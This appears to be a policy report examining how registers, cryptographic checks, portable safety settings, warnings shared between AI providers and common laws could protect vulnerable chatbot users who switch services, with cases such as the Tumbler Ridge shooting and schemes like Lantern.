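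A shared register could also create a list of children. In 2003, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to plan a national register of people who did not want marketing emails. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against creating one with the technology of the time. One concern was that paedophiles could use a register that identified children's email accounts to target them. Parents can already restrict a child's account with some providers without putting the child on a central list.

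Clinicians can judge better than relatives whether someone is ill, and they work under professional rules. But *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who see a therapist may still hide their symptoms. Patients might also hide their chatbot use if mentioning it could get them barred. Registering a patient would tell several technology companies something about that person's health, even if the clinician gave no reason.

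A provider sees the conversations and might notice a delusion before anyone else. It could invite the user to register, leaving the decision to them. If it registered the user without consent, a mistake by that one provider would ban them across the industry. Users might also resent being registered this way. Users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* had mixed views on regulation and were more critical of platforms whose interventions had caused bad experiences.

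Countries disagree about third-party exclusion even for gambling. Some allow only the gambler to ask for it, while others accept requests from relatives or gambling companies, in some cases only with a court order. The European Commission recommended in 2014 that players should normally initiate their own exclusion. This seems a reasonable rule for adults who use AI too, since a wrongful exclusion could deprive someone of a tool they need for work. Any exception should require evidence of serious danger, and the excluded person should get notice, a way to appeal and an end date.

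### Why hashed email addresses are not anonymous

Even a register made up only of volunteers would be sensitive. Providers would need to recognise the people on it without receiving the whole list, and its operator should not learn which chatbots each person uses.

The simplest protection is to hash customer details, as GAMSTOP does. Hashing always turns the same email address into the same string of characters, so a provider can hash its customers' addresses and look for matches on the register.

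But anyone who obtains the hashed list can do the same with guessed addresses. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, using more than six million hashed addresses from data brokers. They hashed about 1.7 billion email addresses from data breaches and looked for matches, which identified 88% of the brokers' addresses. Password-cracking techniques raised this to 97%. Without any leaked data, made-up addresses in typical formats still identified more than half.

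Salting, which adds random characters to each address before hashing it, would not help much. The FTC pointed out in 2004 that the register would have to store those characters alongside the hashes, so an attacker could include them in each guess.

Hashing can also fail to hide people's identities when the recipient already has their email addresses. In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent Facebook hashed email addresses of its users and visitors. Facebook could match these to its own users, so it allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

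A register kept in one place can still reveal who is on it. The FTC considered a system in which marketers would submit their mailing lists and get them back with the registered addresses removed. By comparing the two versions, a marketer could see which of its addresses were registered. The agency would have had no way to tell an honest company from a spammer who submitted the same list. Consumers Union, a consumer group, said it would urge its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if the agency distributed a list of individual addresses to marketers.

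The FTC's main worry was that spammers would discover which addresses were in use. Abuse of an AI register would reveal something more personal, because an unscrupulous companion app could submit a purchased mailing list, find out which people on it were trying to avoid companion apps, and advertise to them.

### Comparing lists in secret

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) gives the example of a security agency that wants to know whether any suspects are on a flight. Neither the agency nor the airline wants to show the other its full list of suspects or passengers.

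*Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes a very small version. Suppose a provider's customer has the number 52, and the only person on the register has the number 47:

1. The provider encrypts 52 and sends the result to the register.
2. Using a kind of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, the register's computer subtracts 47 and multiplies the answer by a secret random number. It never sees the 52.
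3. The provider decrypts the final answer. If the two numbers had been the same, it would be zero. Because they differ, the provider gets a random-looking number that tells it only that there is no match.

Repeating this for every person on the register at every login would be slow. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019), a study of services that check whether a password has leaked, describes a more practical method. In an AI register, the operator would use a secret key to turn each registered email address into a code, and give providers all the codes. To check a customer, the provider would send the operator the customer's email address in disguised form. The operator would apply its key without seeing the real address and return the result. The provider would then remove the disguise and look for the resulting code on its list.

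A thief who stole the codes could not test guesses on their own computer without the key. They would have to send each guess to the register, which could limit the number of requests.

With about a billion leaked passwords, sending every code would take too much data, so password services divide the codes into groups and send only one. This reveals a little about the password, because the request shows which group its code belongs to. A self-exclusion register would probably avoid this, because it would be small enough for every provider to download in full. In one of the systems that Li and colleagues tested, about 16,000 entries took up roughly 1 megabyte. At that size, a register of a million people would take up about 66 megabytes.

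Someone could still misuse the system by asking about one person after another. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), a study that shows how to enumerate WhatsApp accounts, says that private set intersection needs limits on the number of checks and the size of each list. But a large AI provider legitimately needs to check hundreds of millions of accounts, and a limit high enough to allow this would not stop it from slipping in a few million addresses of people who were not its customers. Regular audits could deter this.

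No cryptographic method can hide a customer's request for a block from the provider that has to enforce it. The law would have to prevent the provider from using the request for advertising. Cryptography also cannot recognise a person who comes back with a different email address.

### Passes that do not name the holder

An anonymous credential is a digital pass that proves its holder has a certain permission without revealing who they are. It would reverse the check. Instead of looking for people on a list of those who must stay out, the provider would ask everyone for a pass that lets them in. For companion role-play, this could work as follows:

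1. A person proves their identity once to an independent organisation that issues passes.
2. Their phone creates a random serial number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer confirms that the person has not excluded themselves, then signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The provider checks the signature and switches on role-play. Even if it shows the pass to the issuer, the issuer cannot tell whose it is.

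Each pass would work once and expire within a day. When someone excluded themselves, the issuer would stop signing new passes for them, so the block would take effect within a day. The provider would not know that the person had excluded themselves, because many other people would also lack a pass, including those who had never wanted role-play.

This also prevents people from evading exclusion with a second email address, since a new account still needs a pass. But every adult who wanted role-play would have to prove their identity to the issuer, including the majority who would never exclude themselves. That may be acceptable for one risky feature, especially if the law already requires an age check for it. Requiring a pass for all chat would mean that nobody could chat with an AI without first proving their identity.

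| Method | What it hides | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed addresses | Very little from anyone who can guess or already has the addresses | Second email addresses, theft of the list |
| Private set intersection | Customers' addresses from the register, and other registered people from the provider | Second email addresses, checks on people who are not customers |
| Anonymous passes | The holder's identity from the provider, and the choice of provider from the issuer | Borrowed passes, the need for everyone to obtain one |

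All three work only if providers choose or are forced to take part. None can affect a site that never checks, or a model that runs on the user's own computer.

### Settings that the user carries

Instead of relying on a central list, users could keep their own safety settings and give them to each new provider. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a general model in which people collect their data from different services in a private space that only they can open unless they choose to share it. *Beyond Recall* (2026) likewise argues that individuals should own the profiles that AI systems use to represent them.

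A safety profile could be a short file of instructions, such as no romantic role-play, a reminder to stop at 11 pm and a particular response if the user begins to describe an old delusion. Users could move it between chatbots much as they already import memories from one to another. No organisation would hold a list of vulnerable people, and providers would need only an agreed format to read the file. Users can do part of this today by pasting instructions into a chatbot's settings, though the chatbot may not follow them reliably.

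A profile can also contain much more than a register entry, which makes it more useful and more sensitive. A full account of someone's delusions could help a chatbot avoid reinforcing them, but it could also help a dishonest provider exploit them. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem: a user who gathers personal data from many services and gives it to one AI company lets that company see all of it. The user could lower this risk by giving each provider only the instructions it needs and keeping the medical history private.

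The profile should be able to add protection but not remove it. Otherwise, someone with delusions could use it to tell each new provider's chatbot to agree with them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) would similarly let users choose a chatbot's tone and level of detail, but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone.

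User-held settings are much weaker than a register at holding people to a decision they later regret, because a person can delete a setting or open an account without it. A waiting period before any setting could be loosened would help on the old account but not on a new one. Many people would also never create a profile, and even supporters of user-held data concede that the effort may put people off.

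Carried settings would suit someone who switches chatbots because of price or a new feature and wants to keep their protections. Someone who expects to try to get around the block needs a register or a pass, because they cannot leave either behind when they open a new account.

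## Sharing warnings about users between AI providers

Registers and portable settings begin with a request from the user. A provider could also warn its competitors about a user who has not requested the warning and may not know about it. This would be a form of signal sharing, in which one company warns another about an account, a person or a piece of content.

Warning another provider about a user is easier to justify when the user may hurt other people. The potential victims have not agreed to the risk, so the user's lack of consent matters less. The police can also respond to a threat in ways that a rival chatbot company cannot. When users are a danger only to themselves, the provider can usually ask for their consent before telling anyone. A warning might also lead other companies to turn these users away, and they could lose support they rely on.

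### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Authorities say that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy gave its version of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026).

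Software flagged the account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The company's system for recognising banned users who open new accounts did not detect her second account. OpenAI found it only after the killings, when her name became public, and then told the police about it.

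O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported, and the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the software's thresholds. Solomon later said OpenAI would also apply its new standards to past cases, but according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this. The letter did not commit OpenAI to telling other AI companies about banned users.

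In 30 complaints filed that September, people who were at the school dispute OpenAI's account of the decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says this is false. If the allegation is true, OpenAI recognised the danger but chose not to report it, and the public relations team might also have blocked a warning to competitors.

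The case shows that a ban can fail even within one company, but not that a shared list of banned users would have prevented the killings. The suspect returned to ChatGPT, so a list that OpenAI sent to its competitors would not have affected her second account. If she had gone to a competitor, that company would have had to recognise her from details that OpenAI itself had failed to connect with her second account.

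CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that police had already been in contact with the shooter several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI might still have told them something new about her intentions. Another chatbot company could have done much less than the police with the same information.

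### Canada's response

Canadian politicians have concentrated on what AI companies tell the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a clear legal threshold for such reports, according to paNOW, a local news site. The federal government's digital safety bill, introduced in June 2026, sets no such threshold. It would require chatbot companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of a risk of serious violence, so a company could apparently comply without having any.

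The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt themselves or someone else, and to direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. The chatbot provisions do not require the provider to tell other providers about the user.

Even the bill's limited provisions on police reports have critics. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to do more than the law requires. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, wants more public oversight of chatbot companies but says the answer can't simply be to make the companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police.

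More legislation may follow. In September 2026 British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI to account (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). No country appears to require AI companies to tell one another whom they have banned, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a rule.

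### What technology companies already share

Several existing schemes let competitors exchange warnings, though none was designed for chatbot users in crisis:

| Scheme | What companies share | Who takes part | What a recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Files, web links, accounts and behaviour linked to child sexual abuse | 35 technology and financial companies, including OpenAI | Investigates under its own rules |
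| Thrive | Fingerprints of images and videos that break rules on suicide and self-harm | Meta, Snap and TikTok at the launch | Looks for the same or similar content and decides what to do |
| Fingerprint databases | Fingerprints of known abuse images and videos | Many large online services | Compares them with files on its own service |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Uses the information to protect its models |

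Lantern comes closest to sharing warnings about people. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 because offenders often contact a child on one service and continue on another. Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that a company first acts against the abuse on its own service, then sends a signal to the other companies. The signal might be a fingerprint of an illegal image, a codeword or an account used to try to groom a child. Each recipient has to investigate and find a breach of its own rules before it acts.

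BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, notes that some signals identify people and can include a name, date of birth, gender or contact information. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025), companies must pass a compliance review and sign a legal agreement before they join Lantern.

Between 2023 and 2025, companies shared 2,047,982 signals through Lantern. Those signals contributed to 353,806 enforcement actions, including action against 164,575 accounts and 163,112 web links. Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* reports nearly a million signals in 2025 but only about 77,000 actions that year, or one for every 13 signals.

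The number of accounts that companies acted on fell from 100,000 in 2024, according to Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024*, to 31,504 in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful, because a signal helps only if the same person or file appears on the recipient's service, and the mix of signals may have changed. In 2025, 23 of the 31 companies in the scheme met its criteria for engagement. The totals do not show how many accounts companies closed by mistake.

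The Mental Health Coalition, a non-profit, launched Thrive in September 2024 to help companies share signals about suicide and self-harm content. Meta's *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* (2024) describes it as the first programme to do so. MediaPost's *Meta, TikTok, Snap Partner To Protect People Against Self-Harm Content* explains that companies send hashes of the images and videos, and Social Media Today adds that Thrive uses the same Meta technology as Lantern. A hash could help a recipient find a graphic video before more people see it, but a chatbot provider could not use it to learn that one of its users was suicidal. Thrive does not appear to have published figures on its results or announced a member that is mainly an AI company.

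Fingerprint databases are the oldest and most widely used of these methods. Organisations such as America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that show child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA produces similar hashes for similar images, so it can recognise a picture even after someone has resized it. In 2025, 37 members of the Tech Coalition used PhotoDNA, 21 used Safer Hash and 13 used PDQ. The most common tool for video had 15 users. These figures don't measure how often the tools find abuse or make mistakes.

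AI companies share a different kind of warning through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers ways to bypass a model's safeguards, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect customers who copy their models by training other models on the answers.

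The Frontier Model Forum could in principle also carry warnings about dangerous users. Its *Privacy Notice* says that most of what members share is technical, but that it can occasionally include online identifiers, users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. However, the Forum has no small companies as members, so a warning would not reach the small companion services that some teenagers turned to after Character.AI barred them.

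### Why a file is easier to share than a judgement

A recipient can check a matching file by looking at it. The image is the same on every service and doesn't change over time, and whether it is illegal rarely depends on who uploaded it.

A judgement that someone is suicidal, delusional or dangerous has none of these advantages. It depends on the conversation, and a line that sounds like a threat may be a joke or part of a story. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police. The man said he had been joking, and early the next month a local newspaper reported that police had not arrested or charged him. Reporting him may still have been reasonable, but a competitor that received only the note "threatened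 to kill" would not have known about this uncertainty.

People often disagree when they assess the same text, as clinicians did when they rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, and judging a user's state of mind from a chat is probably no easier. The first provider would have to share some of the conversation for a competitor to check its judgement, which would expose far more than a fingerprint does.

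Lantern's signals about grooming are also judgements about people, but a company that receives one can check the person's existing account for similar behaviour. Someone who has just opened an account with a new chatbot has no history there to check. The new provider must either act on its competitor's warning alone or wait until the person says something worrying, when its own software might detect the problem without the warning.

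### What a warning could add

A warning could still make that software more accurate. Suppose it recognises 90% of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of all users are in crisis, only about 12% of its flags are correct. But if another provider has sent warnings about some users, and a fifth of those users are in crisis, about 96% of the flags within that group are correct. The new provider could then respond earlier or more firmly to signs it would otherwise have to treat with caution.

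This advantage fades as people recover. If only 1% of the group are still in crisis a month later, fewer than half of the flags are correct. A warning about suicidal thoughts should therefore expire quickly, perhaps within days. A warning about planned violence may need to last longer, since eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge killings.

A provider that receives a warning could keep serving the user but leave romantic role-play switched off, watch more closely for signs of crisis or offer a helpline sooner. Mistaken warnings would then do little harm, and vulnerable users would not be cut off from help. Sharing warnings only to get people banned elsewhere would lose both benefits.

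Sharing warnings is most useful if vulnerable people use several services, as most of the gamblers on GamProtect's list did. No comparable figure exists for vulnerable chatbot users.

### Objections to warnings without consent

The most serious objection, as with GamProtect, is that people may stop confiding. Chatbot users might hide suicidal thoughts if admitting them could affect every account they have. The provider would then find it harder to recognise that they were unwell, and would lose its chance to suggest a helpline. Users might also choose a service that never sends warnings. Nobody seems to have measured how much a warning scheme would discourage people from confiding.

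Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page that compiles companies' disclosures, reports that Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed 52,000 of these bans and won 1,700 times, or about 3%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, there would have been about 47,000 mistakes in six months. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. These figures do not separate dangerous users from spammers, so they are weak evidence of how often companies misjudge a threat, but they do suggest that sharing every ban would pass on many errors.

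A user who wins an appeal with one provider would still need the others to correct their records. The user may not know which company sent the warning or which ones received it, and each could blame another for the decision. A fairer scheme would tell the user about the warning unless doing so might endanger someone, give them one place to challenge it, and require the sender to withdraw it everywhere if it was wrong. BSR recommended quality checks on Lantern's signals, a way to report problems with them and, eventually, outside audits.

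Information can also spread beyond the companies that first agreed to share it. When BSR assessed Lantern, only technology companies could join. PayPal and Western Union now take part, and financial companies can receive signals but not send them. This makes sense for investigating people who extort money from children. A similar expansion would be much more worrying if the signals concerned depression, since an insurer or lender could use them against the person they describe. Nothing suggests that Lantern's signals have reached insurers.

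Lantern's membership rule excludes police forces, governments and independent researchers. This limits how directly police and governments can use it, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check for errors. Police may still be able to obtain data from a scheme they can't join. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's privacy notice allows it to disclose personal data in response to a valid legal demand, or when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

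### Limits on sharing health information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies share some personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, which GamProtect's companies chose in Britain. The Frontier Model Forum relies partly on the same ground to share information about threats. Legitimate interests may be enough to share the IP address of a computer that is attacking a model, but not to share a warning that a user is suicidal or delusional, because the GDPR, like British law, gives health data extra protection.

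A provider would also need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions. One is explicit consent, but then the provider could share only warnings the user had agreed to. Another covers threats to life when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which would rarely be true of someone using a chatbot. A national law could also allow sharing for reasons of substantial public interest. Leaving the diagnosis out of the warning may not avoid these rules, judging by the British regulator's advice on GamProtect.

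British law is similar, but the safeguarding provision that the regulator suggested for GamProtect might also cover some chatbot users. A provider would still have to show that it needed to share the information without asking the user, and probably also that less intrusive measures would not work.

The United States has no single privacy law of this kind. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, so it usually does not apply to a company that offers a chatbot to the public. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against such a company if it breaks its privacy promises, as it did when BetterHelp shared hashed email addresses. Some states have stricter rules. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, generally requires consent before a company shares health information for purposes beyond the service the person requested.

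Telling the police about an immediate threat is often easier to defend than telling a competitor. American communications law, for instance, lets companies it covers disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but it has no similar emergency exception for disclosing them to a rival company. Whether the law covers chatbot conversations is unsettled.

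### Limits on cooperation between competitors

Competition law generally allows companies to exchange some information for safety, but it is much stricter about agreements on whom to serve. If OpenAI tells Google that an account has threatened violence and Google decides for itself what to do, the legal risk is fairly low. If all the large providers agree to refuse anyone on a shared list, their agreement starts to look like a boycott. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate separately therefore reduces legal risk as well as mistakes.

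EU law has a useful precedent from lending. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered Asnef-Equifax, a Spanish register that let lenders share information about borrowers. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not reveal which lenders supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. AI providers might have trouble meeting the first condition, since ChatGPT and Gemini received about 80% of visits to generative AI websites in May 2026. Britain also bans agreements that restrict competition, and its regulator might raise the same concern.

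In the United States, uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, lawyers at AI companies are reluctant to let researchers talk to their counterparts at competitors. The government added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Forum's director testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had not discussed how to counter even model copying, which directly harms their business. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the companies were unsure how much they could legally share.

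The *Just Security* article may overstate the antitrust problem for warnings about users. It comes from people who helped develop a bill to change the law, and it accepts that sharing some information about security risks is presumably already legal. Direct competitors have exchanged warnings through Lantern since 2023. As long as each company makes its own decision, privacy and the risk of error may be larger obstacles than antitrust law.

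The bill they support, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information about certain AI risks, including biological weapons, major cyberattacks and the theft of models by hostile states. It would probably cover warnings about a user trying to build a biological weapon, but it would not cover warnings about suicide, self-harm or a shooting with ordinary guns, because it does not list those dangers.

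The bill would also keep companies from using information sharing as cover for a boycott. To reduce a listed risk, companies could agree to limit the use of AI, but they would first have to notify the Justice Department. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. Because the bill changes only antitrust law, they would still need a lawful reason to share anyone's health information.

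A narrow law could extend similar protection to warnings about credible threats to life. A government could go further and require providers to act on such warnings, as Britain requires gambling companies to check GAMSTOP. This would remove most of the doubt about competition law, because providers would be following a legal duty instead of a private agreement. The law would then have to specify how certain a provider must be before it sends a warning, and who is liable when a warning is wrong.

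## Common safety rules and controls on the user's device

Competing providers can protect vulnerable users without sharing those users' identities with one another. If every chatbot has to meet the same safety rules, a user who leaves one provider should find similar protection at the next. Controls on a phone or computer can also stay in place when the user switches providers, because they apply to any service the user opens on that device.

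Common rules work mainly by lowering relative risk (r). Suppose a provider restricts 100 users who each suffered one unit of harm, and 50 of them move. Forty go to large competitors that are as harmful as the original provider, and ten go to small apps that are twice as harmful. They suffer 60 units in total, so the restriction prevents 40% of the harm. If a law halves the harm at the large competitors, the total falls to 40 units and the share prevented rises to 60%. If the law also halves the harm at the small apps, the share rises to 70%.

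These gains depend on users staying with the safer services. If the law reaches only the large competitors, anyone who leaves one of them for a small app suffers two units of harm instead of half a unit. If 14 of the 40 did so, the law would leave this group slightly worse off than before. A rule's benefit therefore depends partly on whether it covers small apps and whether anyone can enforce it against them.

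### California and New York

California has two laws on companion chatbots. One of them, SB 243, was approved by the governor in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It requires companies to have a procedure to stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

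California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Its supporters call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. Under the enacted version, from July 2027 companies must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits (CalMatters, 2026).

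*A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote the bill, lists further duties. Time limits, limits on memory and a ban on notifications apply by default, and only a parent can change them. Companies must tell a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and replies that isolate children from friends and family.

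Enforcement is weaker than the press release suggests. It says that audit findings go to the state's attorney general, but under the enacted law the attorney general has to request a report and have a reason for doing so. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that late amendments also narrowed the situations in which families can sue.

California's rules formally cover small apps. The definition in SB 243, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, includes anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The London developer who recruited users from Character.AI would fall under it if Californians used his site, but making him pay damages would be much harder.

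New York's law also requires crisis referrals and a notice that the chatbot is not human, shown at the start of a conversation and every three hours. But it excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as research or efficiency. Fraser and colleagues point out that this may exempt ChatGPT, whereas California exempts only systems used solely for such purposes. A New Yorker who leaves a companion app for a general-purpose chatbot may therefore lose the law's protection, although some general-purpose chatbots did much less harm in tests than companion apps.

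### Federal proposals

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the committee advanced four proposals that day that together covered addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless".

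Other bills differ on whether minors should have access at all. According to ITIF, the GUARD Act would make companion services verify every user's age and bar anyone under 18. The CHATBOT Act would instead let parents set time limits and privacy settings. A revised version of the CHAT Act would rely on users to state their own age and require protective settings for minors.

### Australia, the EU and Britain

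Australia's code covers any online service that could produce harmful material, whether or not it offers companionship. Companies must assess that risk and check users' ages if it is high. If the risk is medium, they can choose between age checks and measures that make harmful answers less likely.

The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must require their customers to follow the code and Australian law, give users a way to complain, and report to the regulator, eSafety. These requirements put some pressure on the supply of open-weight models, although a platform cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it.

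| | Main duties | Small companion apps | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referral for all users, with audits, risk assessments and parental settings for minors | Covered if available in the state | Public prosecutors and lawsuits by people harmed |
| New York | Crisis referral and regular notices that the chatbot is not human | Covered | State attorney general |
| Australia | Risk assessment, then age checks or safer answers | Covered, as are platforms that distribute models | Regulator, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million |

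Australia offers some evidence that a regulator can influence small services. The three that eSafety questioned had all restricted access or reported better safeguards by March 2026. But eSafety had written to those companies individually, and a site that no regulator has noticed has less reason to change.

The code barely addresses emotional dependence, which can develop over months of conversation without a single prohibited sentence. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, but it has no detailed rules for companion chatbots. Britain planned to give online platforms a broad duty of care but ended up with a list of fairly specific rules. Fraser and colleagues regard this as a warning, because a company that follows such a list is protected from liability even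 if its users come to harm.

### Age limits or safer design

The GUARD Act's sponsors want to keep minors away from AI companions altogether. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that he thought might do this. In a message quoted by the California Legislature, he argued that the state could not prepare children for a world full of AI by preventing them from using it. SB 1119 was the compromise between these positions.

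Fraser and colleagues accept age limits and filters for harmful content, but consider them insufficient because adults can become vulnerable too. They propose that companion providers have a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests.

Data & Society, a research institute, also wants rules that protect users of all ages. The rules would ban chatbots from simulating physical closeness or encouraging users to isolate themselves, require them to become less engaging as a conversation goes on, and treat reinforcing a delusion as a safety failure. The institute's researchers spent more than a year talking to users, clinicians and developers. Most users already knew that the chatbot was not human, so the institute doubts that reminding them will help much.

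ITIF opposes age checks for everyone and broad duties of care. It argues that vague duties would invite lawsuits and lead companies to withhold useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. It also objects to bans on flattery, because people disagree about what counts as flattery and because a study in *Science* found that users prefer flattering models even when their advice is bad.

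That study can also support the opposite conclusion. If users prefer flattery, a company that reduces it alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so a common rule would make reducing it easier. OpenAI supported SB 1119, and *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026) explains that companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements.

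Design duties suit people who move between providers better than age limits do, because they can protect an adult in crisis from the first message, before the new provider knows anything about that person. ITIF's objection to vague wording applies to a ban on "excessive" flattery, but much less to a duty to refer suicidal users to help. ITIF itself supports crisis referrals, as do Data & Society and both state laws, so they are the easiest common rule to agree on.

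### Voluntary standards

Companies can also agree on standards without waiting for a law. ITIF wants industry coalitions to set common rules on emotional dependence and on what a chatbot should do when someone talks about self-harm. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that companies know their products best and can change them quickly. They consider OpenAI's approach to emotional dependence more advanced than the rules in Australia, California or New York. But nobody can enforce a company's own policy, and outsiders can rarely tell how consistently the company follows it.

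A shared test would make companies' promises easier to check. An independent group could hold the same conversations with every chatbot through its public app and publish the results. Researchers have already written suitable test conversations for suicidal users, teenagers and people with delusions, and found large differences between services. Publishing the results would lower r if companies fixed the faults, or if parents and clinicians used the results to direct people to safer services. The testers would have to keep some conversations secret so that companies could not train their models on them. They could test small apps without permission, but could not force the developers to improve them.

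Providers could also share a crisis-referral service. One organisation would check which helplines are open in each country and language, and even a two-person company could use its list. ITIF names eight states besides California that require or propose similar referrals, so many companies need the same information. The service would lower r for people in crisis whichever provider they moved to, as long as they used the help it offered.

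More referrals would require more helpline staff. If 5% of the estimated 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning contacted a helpline, helplines would receive 60,000 extra calls or messages a week. It might be reasonable to require providers that refer people to helplines to help pay for them.

Model developers can reach small apps more directly. Many of these apps pay to use a large company's model, so the developer can require crisis referrals and protections for minors, and cut off apps that don't comply. This would lower r at many small services at once, without anyone having to find and sue each one.

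However, an app can switch suppliers as easily as a user can switch chatbots. If one developer imposes strict conditions, the app may move to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Developers could prevent some of this by adopting the same conditions, although an agreement to refuse certain customers would raise the competition-law problems discussed earlier. They do not appear to have adopted common conditions yet.

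### Age signals from the device

When teenagers move to a new chatbot, their age settings stay with the old one. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, addresses this by making the device supply the information:

1. Whoever sets up the phone or computer enters the user's age.
2. The operating system or app store converts it into an age bracket, such as 13 to 15.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app requests the bracket.
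4. The app applies the protections for that age.

As passed, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before SB 1119's main duties begin. SB 1119 requires companion chatbots to use the signal.

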